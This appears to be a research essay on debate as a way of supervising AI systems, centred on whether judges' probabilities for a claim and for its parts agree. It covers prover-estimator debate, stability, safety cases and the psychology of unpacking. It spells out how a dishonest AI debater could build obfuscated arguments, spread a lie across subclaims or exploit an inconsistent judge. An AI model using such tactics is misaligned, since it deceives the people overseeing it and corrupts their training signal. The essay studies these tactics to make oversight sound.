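# Do debate judges give the same answer to a claim and to its parts? Unpacking effects as a test

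## What is a debate judge asked, and when are two verdicts inconsistent?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue over a question and a judge decides who won, which sets each system's reward in training. In the basic version, each debater states an answer, the two take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the debater who gave the more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical question.

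The toy example in "AI safety via debate" is about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one path through a very large tree of points and counterpoints, without listing every consideration for and against each destination. The hope is that a single path, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the whole tree.

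The question that reaches the judge can therefore be very small. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes an AI system that writes a large software change while a second system reviews it. The reviewer objects that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a library that the function calls, then to the library's documentation, and finally to which version of the library the production machines run. The judge looks up the version without having to read the rest of the code.

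This efficiency is much of the appeal, because human attention is scarce. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate an idealised judge must inspect to decide it correctly, and proves that a number growing only with the logarithm of the input's size is enough, even for very hard problems. There may still be too many debates for people to judge, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human's decisions and letting it judge most of the debates. "Judge" below means either the person or such a model.

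The judge rules on one part of a claim, and that ruling counts towards the whole claim. Would the same judge have given an answer that agrees if asked about the whole claim directly?

### A five-step argument

Suppose a haulage firm asks an AI system whether an old road bridge will carry a crane, with no other traffic on it. The system says yes and gives five steps:

1. The 1974 drawings show the bridge as the builders left it.
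2. Rust has eaten no more than a tenth of the steel in the main girders.
3. Girders of that design, with a tenth of the steel gone, can carry 60 tonnes.
4. The crane weighs no more than 40 tonnes with everything on board.
5. Every other part of the bridge is at least as strong as the girders.

We call "all five steps are correct" the argument claim and "the bridge will carry the crane" the crane claim. Both are compound claims, meaning that their truth depends on several smaller claims, called subclaims. Here the subclaims are the five steps. A decomposition is a particular way of breaking a compound claim into subclaims.

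An opposing debater might attack step 2 and produce a photograph from the last inspection. The judge then rules on step 2, or on something smaller, such as whether a dark patch in the photograph is surface rust or a hole. A subclaim that goes to the judge without being broken down further is a leaf. If someone instead asks the judge how probable it is that all five steps are correct, the answer is a direct verdict on the argument claim.

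### Coherence and accuracy

A set of probability judgments is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Coherence concerns only how a judge's answers relate to one another, so coherent answers can still be wrong about the bridge. A judge who gives each step 0.9, treats the steps as independent and gives the argument claim 0.59 is coherent, but is badly wrong about step 1 if the drawings in the file belong to a different bridge. A judge whose answers contradict one another may still be right that the crane will cross safely.

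Most research on debate measures accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for instance, human judges' accuracy on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.61% after it. Those judges could have become more accurate without becoming more coherent.

Coherence is worth measuring separately from accuracy because a supervisor can check it without knowing the correct answer, and debate is meant for questions where the supervisor doesn't know it. If one judge gives two inconsistent verdicts, the supervisor can tell that at least one of them is wrong.

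Two verdicts can be inconsistent only if they rest on the same evidence. In the holiday debate, a listener might favour Bali, then Alaska after hearing about the passport, then Bali again after hearing about the expedited service. These changes are consistent with the rules of probability because the listener is learning new information. Similarly, if the judge of the bridge argument sees the inspection photograph after giving the direct verdict but before ruling on step 2, the two answers may differ only because the judge has updated on the photograph.

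### Equivalent and merely sufficient decompositions

Together, the five steps are equivalent to the argument claim, which is true exactly when all five are true. They are only sufficient for the crane claim. If all five are true, the bridge carries the crane, but it may also carry the crane if one of them is false. For example, step 3 could be off by ten tonnes and the bridge would still carry the crane. A debater who shows that a step is false has therefore refuted the argument claim but not the crane claim.

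This changes what coherence demands. With an equivalent decomposition, the probability of the compound claim must equal the probability that the subclaims all hold. With a sufficient one it must be at least that high, and it can be a good deal higher. Say the judge puts the argument claim at 0.59 and thinks that, if some step is wrong, the bridge still has a 0.6 chance of holding. The crane claim should then get

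0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 ≈ 0.84.

The values 0.84 and 0.59 are consistent, because only a verdict on the crane claim below 0.59 would break a rule. Also asking the judge how likely the conclusion is if the argument fails makes the one-sided test exact again, but that situation is rather hard to imagine.

The two relations are easy to confuse, and the theoretical literature on debate contains both. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) define an aggregator as the rule that turns answers on the subclaims into an answer on the claim. Their definition requires equivalence, meaning that the aggregator must return the correct answer to the claim, yes or no, whenever the answers to the subclaims are correct. Their simplest example is the rule "accept if every subclaim is true", but they explain it informally by saying that true supporting subclaims make the original claim true.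 That explanation describes only sufficiency, which the bridge argument satisfies even though it fails the definition.

An equivalent decomposition need not be a conjunction either. Li and colleagues also consider a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers in an area are correct and support it. If five independent subclaims each have probability 0.8, the chance that all five are true is about 0.33, while the chance that at least three are true is about 0.94. The same five answers from the judge can therefore imply a rejection or a confident acceptance, depending on the rule for combining them, so that rule has to be settled before anyone compares verdicts. The rest of this section deals with conjunctions and with mutually exclusive parts.

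### What the rules of probability permit

In the simple case, a claim is true exactly when one of several mutually exclusive parts is true, so the probabilities of the parts must add up to the probability of the claim. For example, if the bridge argument contains a flaw, its first flaw is in exactly one of its five steps. Splitting the claim "this argument contains a flaw" by the step where the first flaw occurs therefore gives five mutually exclusive parts, called the first-flaw partition. A judge who gives these parts probabilities of 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.07 must give the claim a probability of 0.41.

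The word "first" makes the claims mutually exclusive. Without it, "step 1 is wrong" and "step 2 is wrong" can both be true, so adding their probabilities double-counts the cases where both steps are wrong, and the total is only an upper bound on the probability of a flaw.

That ceiling leads directly to the rule for conjunctions. Suppose the judge gives each of the five steps 0.9, so that each has a 0.1 chance of being wrong. If the errors never coincide, the chance that something is wrong is the full 0.5, and the argument claim gets 0.5. If the errors always coincide, so that either everything is right or everything is wrong, the chance that something is wrong is only 0.1, and the argument claim gets 0.9. Every value in between is possible. For n subclaims with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

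max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n true) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ.

If the steps are independent, meaning that learning whether one is right or wrong doesn't change the probabilities of the others, the probability of the whole argument is the product of the steps' probabilities, which is one point in this range. For five steps at 0.9, the product is 0.59. A direct verdict of 0.95 is incoherent because it makes the whole argument more probable than any of its steps. A direct verdict of 0.75 is well above the product but still coherent.

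A judge could reasonably say 0.75, because steps 2 and 5 of the bridge argument rely on the same inspection. An inspector who was careless about the girders was probably careless about the bearings too, so errors in those two steps will tend to occur together. The argument is therefore more likely to have no errors than it would be if errors in the two steps were independent.

The width of the permitted range depends a lot on how confident the judge is:

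| Judge's probability for each of five steps | Lowest coherent verdict on "all five are correct" | If the steps are independent | Highest coherent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

If a judge gives each step a probability of 0.8, practically any direct verdict of 0.8 or lower passes, so the bounds detect little besides gross violations. Assuming that the steps are independent would make the test stricter, but it would also mark judges as inconsistent for correctly noticing that two steps share a source.

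### Asking for each step given the earlier ones

The way out is to ask different questions. In place of the probability of each step on its own, the judge gives the probability of step 1, then the probability of step 2 supposing that step 1 is correct, then the probability of step 3 supposing that steps 1 and 2 are correct, and so on. Write these answers as q₁, …, q₅. By the definition of conditional probability,

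P(all five correct) = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅.

No assumption about independence enters. Whatever connections the judge sees among the steps are already inside the answers, and the product is exact.

Suppose two judges each give all five steps of an argument 0.9 when asked about each step in isolation. Judge A sees no connection between the steps, so A's conditional answers are also 0.9 each, and they multiply to 0.59. Judge B thinks each step is more likely if the earlier ones are true, and gives conditional answers of 0.90, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, which multiply to 0.75. If both judges then give the argument claim 0.75 when asked directly, only Judge B is coherent, and the isolated answers can't reveal this because they are the same for both judges.

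Conditional questions are also fairly close to what a debate judge already does. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a long mathematical proof that narrows to four lines, with both debaters accepting lines 1 to 3 and disagreeing about line 4. The judge can take the agreed lines as given and ask whether the fourth follows. A judge who privately doubts line 2 should still suppose it is true when answering about line 4, because q₂ already reflects that doubt.

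The quantity to measure can now have a definition. The recomposed verdict is the probability of the compound claim calculated from the judge's answers on the subclaims: for a conjunction, the product of the conditional answers. The decomposition gap is

decomposition gap = direct verdict − recomposed verdict.

Judge A's gap is 0.75 − 0.59 = 0.16, and Judge B's is zero. A positive gap means that the judge scores the whole claim higher than its own answers about the parts allow.

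When the parts of a claim are mutually exclusive, the recomposed verdict is the sum of their probabilities. Judge A's conditional answers imply the first-flaw probabilities given earlier: 0.10 for step 1, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for step 2, about 0.08 for step 3 and so on, for a total of 0.41. If A's answers to a claim and to its denial add up to one, A's direct verdict on "there is a flaw somewhere" is 0.25, so the gap is 0.25 − 0.41 = −0.16. The gap on "there is no flaw" is then +0.16. Both gaps reflect the same incoherence, which is that A trusts the argument more than its conditional answers imply, and the sign depends only on whether the claim asserts or denies a flaw.

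All of this requires the decomposition to be equivalent to the claim. The steps of the crane claim are only sufficient, so a negative gap would still be a violation, but a positive gap could not be interpreted until the judge had also answered whether the bridge would hold even if a step were false.

### Why yes-or-no verdicts mislead

Theoretical work on debate usually models the judge as a function that returns either true or false, as Irving and colleagues and Li and colleagues do. A natural way to test consistency would be to ask judges for the same kind of binary verdict on each step and on the whole argument, then look for judges who accept every step but reject the argument.

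Such judges may be doing nothing wrong. A judge that accepts any claim with a probability above 0.5 will accept each of five independent steps with a probability of 0.8, but reject the argument claim, which has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 0.33. Each verdict is correct by the judge's rule, and the probabilities behind the verdicts are coherent.

A stricter threshold doesn't help. If the judge accepts only claims with a probability above 0.9, it accepts each of five independent steps at 0.92 but rejects their conjunction, at 0.66. Longer arguments make the problem worse. For the conjunction to reach 0.5, each step needs a probability of about 0.87 if there are five independent steps, and about 0.97 if there are twenty.

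Yes-or-no answers can also hide a real gap. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of five conditional questions and to the whole argument, all six yes-or-no answers will be yes. But the recomposed verdict, the product of the five conditional answers, is 0.77, which is 0.18 below the judge's direct verdict. A test of coherence therefore has to collect probabilities, or something from which a researcher can recover them.

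Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters should have to state how confident they are in each point. This replaces a yes or no with a number. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if its stated confidence is too high. The paper adds that such debates need to be tested in experiments, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

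Philosophers know the underlying pattern as the preface paradox. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) considers a writer who believes each statement in a new book but, having received corrections to earlier books, also believes that this one contains a mistake. Each belief looks reasonable, but together they are logically inconsistent because they cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively concluded that each belief is rational on its own but the set is not, and he noted the unwelcome consequence that the writer would have to change some of these beliefs. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he instead allows that holding an inconsistent set of beliefs can be rational, and he treats the step from believing several things separately to believing them jointly as unreliable under uncertainty.

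The difficulty mostly goes away when beliefs are stated as probabilities. If a book contains 300 independent statements, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, it has about a 5% chance of containing no error. The writer can consistently be nearly sure of each statement and nearly sure that the book contains a mistake. The inconsistency appears when "nearly sure" becomes a flat "yes". Philosophers still argue about what a person ought to believe outright, but a test that asks for probabilities doesn't need to settle that question.

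The same problem arises in court. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that a claim with several elements is more likely true than not. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) uses the example of a negligence claim with three elements: breach of duty, causation and damages. If the elements are independent and the claimant proves each to a probability of 0.6, the probability of the whole claim is 0.216. The claimant therefore wins if the jury applies the standard to each element separately, but loses if it applies the standard to the claim as a whole.

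Schwartz and Sober think legal theorists have made too much of this paradox. It arises only if proving each element is *sufficient* to win, and they argue that under most American jury instructions it is only necessary. They also point out that the elements of a claim are usually dependent, so the probabilities to multiply are conditional ones, which gives a figure higher than 0.216. The point about dependence applies directly to debate. The point about jury instructions applies less well, because a jury that has gone through the elements can still consider the claim as a whole, whereas a debate that ends with a ruling on one leaf has no later stage at which anyone does so.

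Other legal replies would change how the fact-finder compares or combines probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes Edward Cheng's proposal to compare the claimant's full story with each rival story separately. With five independent steps at 0.8, "all five are correct" has a probability of 0.33, while each story with a single error, such as "only step 2 is wrong", has a probability of 0.08. The whole argument is therefore four times as probable as any of these rivals, but only about half as probable as "something is wrong somewhere", at 0.67. This is in essence the objection that Rafal Urbaniak raised against Cheng. A judge who weighs an argument against one suggested flaw at a time could likewise accept an argument that probably contains an error, without noticing the mistake.

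Clermont, in *Death of paradox*, uses fuzzy logic, a system for degrees of truth in which a conjunction is as true as its least true part. Applied to probabilities, this rule always gives the top of the coherent range. For five steps at 0.9 it gives 0.9, which is right only if the errors always coincide. A debate judge who reasoned this way while giving a conditional answer of 0.9 for each step would have a gap of 0.31.

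Another reply, the holistic one, is that the fact-finder should assess the composite claim directly, in light of all the evidence. This means trusting the direct verdict over the recomposed one. Legal probabilists can adopt this reply because a jury hears the whole case. Debate is for claims too large for the judge to take in whole, so the direct verdict is usually unavailable. A researcher who wants both verdicts from the same judge therefore has to work with arguments about the size of the bridge argument.

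## Where does debate theory depend on the judge's consistency?

In the mathematical models of debate, the answer to a compound claim follows from the answers to its subclaims, and the human judges only the leaves, the claims that aren't broken down further. The models don't include the human's direct verdict on the compound claim, so no theorem compares that verdict with the derived answer.

The human in these models is an "oracle", a computer science term for a source that answers any question in one step and whose inner workings don't matter. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a researcher who gives an AI system a written plan for reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement, so each study requires a question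 to the oracle. One AI system writes out the whole review and predicts how a human would answer each of these questions. Its opponent picks one step that it considers wrong, and the human checks that step but is never asked whether caffeine helps students learn. The protocol succeeds if it gives the AI systems the same incentives they would have if a human had unlimited time to answer every question in the plan.

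The model allows for a human judge whose answers vary. In that case, the first system predicts a probability for each answer, and when the opponent challenges a prediction, the protocol samples the judge's answers to that question to check whether the probability is about right. This handles a judge who wavers on a single question, but not one whose steady answers to two different questions conflict.

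In recursive debate, the debaters keep splitting a claim until they reach a leaf, which a human answers directly. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent the resulting tree with a rule that takes the answers to a few subclaims and returns the answer to the claim above them. Their simplest case is a long calculation. If it has 1,024 steps, the claim "every step is correct" splits into one claim about the first 512 steps and another about the last 512, and ten rounds of halving lead to a single step. The rule at every level is "and". Because the rule determines the correct answer to every claim above the leaves, the verdict reached by combining the human's answers is correct by definition.

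A judge's inconsistency still affects debate. A debater who chooses how to split a claim also chooses which leaf questions the judge may face. The idea that the full tree leads to the truth is only a hypothesis, and it depends on how people answer the leaf questions. Some protocols also ask the judge about a whole argument.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Recursive debate had problems in practice before anyone worried about the judge's coherence. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems between human debaters, with human judges. A dishonest debater could often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. To the judge, this looks much like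 a debate in which an opponent casts vague doubt on a long but sound argument.

They give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a claim A that has an even chance of being true, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false, and if A is false, the first is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one to attack. The dishonest debater then does the same to each half with new fifty-fifty claims. Ten rounds of this produce 1,024 claims, of which one is false. A judge who gives each claim a probability of 0.999 is almost exactly right about every claim, yet the argument is certainly unsound.

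The physics debates had a milder form of the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments that already had about 30 claims each when less than half written out. The largest disagreement at the leaves was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable. If thirty steps are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.74 when each has probability 0.99, but 0.29 when each has probability 0.96. A difference of three percentage points per step can therefore determine whether the judge should probably accept or reject the argument.

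Their rules already dealt with dependence between claims by asking for conditional probabilities, but they asked the debaters for these and not the judge.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It is enough to be sensibly uncertain about where the flaw might be. The protocol runs as follows:

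1. The prover, Alice, answers the main question yes or no. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice declares Bob's latest probability too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The protocol works out what Bob's new numbers imply about the claim above, and compares this with the number he gave that claim earlier. If the two differ in the direction Alice named, Bob pays her. If they differ in the other direction, she pays him.
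5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat with that subclaim and Bob's number for it.
6. In the last round the human answers a leaf question, and the payment depends on how far Bob's number was from the human's answer.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the plain-language account by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Bob may give each subclaim a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true. In the July 2026 version of the full paper, he assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, which provides those conditional probabilities and more.

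Suppose Bob answers as Judge A did, with 0.75 for the bridge argument and numbers for its steps that imply 0.59. Alice then earns on average 0.16 times the stake for that round if she declared 0.75 too high, and loses the same amount if she declared it too low. She has to commit before she sees the new numbers, so she profits only if she can predict Bob's mistakes.

That 0.16 decomposition gap is Bob's, not the human's, and he is penalized for it. The human gives one answer at the end, and no round compares it with another human answer.

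Obfuscation now helps Alice very little. Suppose she splits a claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 0.1 chance of being false. Alice will almost certainly pursue a true one, so Bob is off by only 0.1, and if she does the same again he is off by 0.01. In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any Alice there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell from the truth, and that he doesn't need much more computation than she does. The proof shows that such a Bob exists, but nobody can run its procedure because it requires the true answers at every step. The bound on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the result is useful only when claims are split into a few subclaims.

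### What stability demands of an argument

An honest Alice needs protection too, because Bob can spread a lie across many subclaims. Suppose a true claim is the conjunction of ten true subclaims, and Bob dishonestly gives the claim a probability of 0.5. In the next round he gives each subclaim 0.95 and says that at most one of them is false. The ten chances of 0.05 add up to 0.5, so his probabilities are consistent and Alice earns nothing in that round. She can now pursue only one subclaim, on which Bob is off by 0.05.

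The paper limits this with a condition called ρ-stability. Replace the correct answers to the subclaims with uncertain ones, each wrong with probability at most ε. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are correlated,

P(the claim above comes out wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

This is the corrected form of the condition. An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The last three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error.

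A plain conjunction of ten true subclaims does badly on this test. Suppose each subclaim drops from 1 to 0.95, so ε is 0.05. If the errors are independent, the conjunction falls to 0.60, a drop of eight times ε. If the errors never coincide, it falls to 0.50, a drop of ten times ε. The condition covers every pattern of errors, so ρ has to be 10, and in general a true conjunction needs a ρ equal to its number of subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim about the majority of studies of a drug. If two-thirds of the studies support the drug, overturning the majority requires discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

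A large ρ means that training needs many debates. To stop Bob from gaining by diluted lies, the protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round, which makes the reward for a correct top-level answer small by comparison. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates for ρ = 4 and about 1,000 for ρ = 10. For a plain ten-part conjunction, prover-estimator debate has no advantage over a protocol in which the opponent challenges one of the ten subclaims at random, which also needs about 1,000 debates.

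The stability requirement is a problem for sound arguments. If a conjunction is false because a single subclaim is false, only an error about that subclaim can make it come out true, and ρ is 1. But the correct bridge argument and the correct mathematical proof count as unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this. Their protocol is safe without stability, in that Bob can still defeat a dishonest Alice, but it will also reject honest arguments that have no stable form. For mathematics, they suggest asking the debaters for proofs that a computer can check.

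In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes interpreted stability as excluding any argument in which errors accumulate, including conjunctions. The corrected condition is a bit more lenient because it allows conjunctions, though with a tradeoff. Her wider objection still applies. She had always considered the hard part to be telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a protocol can easily avoid being fooled if it ignores every argument that might be obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't distinguish true from false when the decomposition is unstable.

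As a remedy, Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed in 2025 to back each leaf claim with several independent pieces of evidence and go by the majority, an error-correction method due to John von Neumann. If each piece of evidence is reliable with probability 0.95, the ten-part conjunction is reliable with probability 0.60 with one piece per subclaim, 0.93 with three, and 0.99 with five.

This argument depends on the pieces of evidence being independent. If three inspection reports copied the same measurement, they are right or wrong together, and the conjunction is back at 0.60. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell whether they are independent. The corrected condition has to hold for every pattern of correlation, so independent evidence does not make it easier to meet. If each piece fails with probability 0.05, then in the worst case errors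 come in pairs and a majority of three fails with probability 0.075, which is worse than relying on one piece. The July 2026 paper drops the theorem about independent evidence and leaves open which problems have stable decompositions.

### A judge whose answers conflict

The proofs take the human judge's leaf answers as given. Suppose Alice can settle step 2 of the bridge argument, on how much steel has rusted away, by two equivalent routes that rely on the same photograph. The first ends with the question "Is at least nine-tenths of the steel still there?" and the second with "Has more than a tenth of the steel gone?". A judge who leans towards "yes" says yes to each question 60% of the time. Step 2 then comes out true 60% of the time by the first route, which needs a "yes", and 40% of the time by the second, which needs a "no".

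Bob has to give a number for step 2 before he knows which route Alice will take. If he says 0.5, she can take the first route and argue that his number is too low, or take the second and argue that it is too high. Once he matches the judge on the leaf question, either choice earns her 0.1 times the stake. If he says 0.6, she takes the second route and earns 0.2 times the stake. Bob has no safe number, even though he is only trying to match the judge, because the judge's answers are inconsistent. The soundness proof doesn't cover this case, because in the proof every claim in the tree has one correct answer, regardless of which subclaims Alice uses to reach it.

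Charlie Steiner raised a version of this worry in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, using the example of a judge who rates cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. Bob might defend himself by predicting the human's probabilities, but those may be inconsistent, so Alice could catch him either for disagreeing with the human or for contradicting himself. Irving didn't dispute this, but replied that safety depends on two questions. The first is whether the full computation, with every branch explored, would be safe even with small errors in it. The second is whether training by debate gets close to that computation. He wrote that systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, before the question about training even arises.

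### Would the full tree lead to the truth?

The first of Irving's questions is central to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside the AI company that trained it by debate.

Buhl and colleagues use M for the full computation, which would write out every argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges rule on every path. M is far too large to run. Their case depends on debate giving nearly the same outputs as M, and on M's outputs being mostly true. They present the second condition as a hypothesis and list what could make it false.

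Buhl and colleagues see judges' errors as a threat only if they are systematic, as when a claim plays on human biases or emotions. They expect random errors to average out over the course of training. A decomposition gap would count as a systematic error if it went in the same direction for most judges. Trial debates could provide some evidence of such errors, because in fields such as mathematics researchers can compare judges' decisions with known answers. In other fields they could look for familiar biases but might miss unfamiliar ones, and nobody has established how small a systematic error has to be to be acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case to secure.

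The tree can also be flawed even if every leaf answer is correct, because a debater can use the same term in different senses in different subclaims. In the bridge argument, "can carry 60 tonnes" might refer to a stationary load in step 3 and a moving load in the conclusion. A judge who sees only one leaf can't notice the change, but someone who read all five steps together might, and then the direct verdict would be the better one.

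Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy for shifting meanings. The protocol saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which branch the debate later followed, so it can't tailor its answer to that branch. Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate has no such step.

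In his reply to Steiner, Irving also hoped for protocols that withstand some kinds of systematic error. One such protocol would let Bob overwrite the judge's answers on a small fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could then win only with an argument that survives every such set of changes.

ε is hard to choose because many of the questions have no known answer to check the judge against. Developers could pay for slower, more expert answers to a sample of them. They could also raise ε until debate stops settling useful questions and then lower it a little, but that measures how large an ε debate can tolerate, not how often the judge is wrong. Even a tiny ε may let Bob overwrite too much. The leaf questions that bear on one bridge could make up far less than ε of the total, so Bob could overwrite all of them if he chooses after hearing the main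 question.

It also matters which questions are included in the fraction. A judge who is wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask could be wrong on most of the questions that trained debaters steer towards. The rule suits a judge who is badly wrong about a few things, but a judge who overrates every leaf by a few points has no small set of bad answers for Bob to overwrite. In a long conjunction, these errors are enough to change the result.

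### Protocols that ask about a whole argument

In Irving and colleagues' basic version of debate, the judge reads the entire exchange and picks a winner. This is close to a direct verdict, and the judge has to combine the points without a rule.

Structured protocols can still require the judge to decide how the parts of an argument bear on the whole. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims that together left a misleading impression, while the honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute and found nothing wrong with it. So they added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given all the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater can choose to pursue that question, and if the debate ends there, the judge has to decide how the claims, taken together, bear on the answer.

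Prover-estimator debate exists in both forms. In the paper, the protocol computes what Bob's numbers for the subclaims imply. In the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, the judge decides in each round whether those numbers are consistent with Bob's earlier one. Suppose Bob gives 0.95 to the whole bridge argument and then 0.95 to each of its five steps, given the earlier ones. The paper's protocol computes that the steps imply only about 0.77 for the whole argument, and Alice gains reward at Bob's expense if she declared his first number too high. A human judge who feels that five very probable steps make a very probable argument would accept Bob's numbers as consistent.

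## How does breaking an event into parts change its judged probability?

Most psychological research on splitting an event concerns parts joined by "or". For example, a death is a homicide if the killer was an acquaintance or a stranger. The first-flaw partition of the bridge argument has the same form. When the parts are mutually exclusive, the probabilities people assign to them usually add up to more than the probability they assign to the whole, a pattern called subadditivity. In the reverse pattern, superadditivity, they add up to less.

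The best-known explanation comes from *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), which proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The packed description "natural causes" names an event as a whole, while the unpacked description "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" lists components of the same event. In the paper's cause-of-death study, people judged the unpacked version more probable.

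### Support theory

In support theory, each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for A seems to the judge. Support can come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how much a student resembles a typical engineer. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability that it is A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The 1994 theory added two assumptions. Unpacking a description can raise its support but never lower it, and an unpacked description has exactly as much support as its parts have in total. Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997), in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*, relaxed the second assumption. If A₁ and A₂ are mutually exclusive and together make up A, the revised theory says

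s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The left-hand inequality is about listing the parts within a single question, while the right-hand one is about evaluating each part by itself. The two manipulations are easy to confuse because both involve "unpacking".

In an example with invented numbers, a judge has to say whether a death was a homicide or an accident. The packed description "homicide" has a support of 4 and "accident" has 6.

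| Question | Support for the description | Support for the alternative | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it homicide? | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Was it homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger? | 5 | 6 | 0.45 |
| Was it homicide by an acquaintance? | 3 | 7 | 0.30 |
| Was it homicide by a stranger? | 2.5 | 7 | 0.26 |

Listing the two kinds of homicide raises the judged probability from 0.40 to 0.45. Asking about each kind separately gives 0.30 and 0.26, which add up to 0.56. The decomposition gap is therefore −0.16 if the direct question refers only to "homicide" and −0.11 if it lists both kinds.

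The last two rows give the alternative a support of 7 because possibilities get less support when packed into "something else" than when evaluated separately. When the question is about an acquaintance, the alternative is "a stranger killed the victim, or it was an accident". Those two possibilities have supports of 2.5 and 6 when evaluated separately, or 8.5 together. In the question about a stranger, the alternative's parts would likewise add up to 9. With 8.5 and 9 in place of the two 7s, the separate judgments would add up to 0.48. So most of the rise from 0.45 to 0.56 comes from underrating the alternatives, and only a little from the parts having more support of their own.

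### Four majors that add up to more than one

The clearest demonstrations use a set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true, so their probabilities should total 100%. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, asked 115 students and staff at Stanford University about students who each had one of four majors (economics, political science, psychology or sociology). Participants learned one course that a student had taken, such as statistics, and judged the probability that the student had a particular major. Each participant judged all four majors for each of four courses. The questions came in a mixed order and used different first names, to avoid prompting participants to make their answers add up.

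For the statistics course, the average answers were 0.66 for economics, 0.59 for psychology, 0.52 for sociology and 0.41 for political science. They total 2.18, more than twice what the rules of probability allow. Only seven of the 115 participants had totals of 1 or less, even though the instructions said that giving one major 35% leaves 65% for the others combined.

Koehler and colleagues model this by setting the support for "some other major" to w times the combined support of the other three majors, where w is between 0 and 1. If all four majors have equal support, each gets a probability of 1/(1 + 3w). With w = 1, each probability is 0.25 and the four add up to 1. With w = 0.5, each is 0.40 and they add up to 1.6. A total of 2.18 would need a w of about 0.28, meaning that evidence for a major counts for little more than a quarter as much when the major is grouped into "some other major".

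Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, note that when people judge one single possibility against another, the two probabilities typically add up to 1. A general tendency to favour whatever the question mentions would push that total above 1, as it would with four possibilities. This suggests that the excess with four comes from packing several alternatives together, although *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* derives the same pattern from noisy mental sampling.

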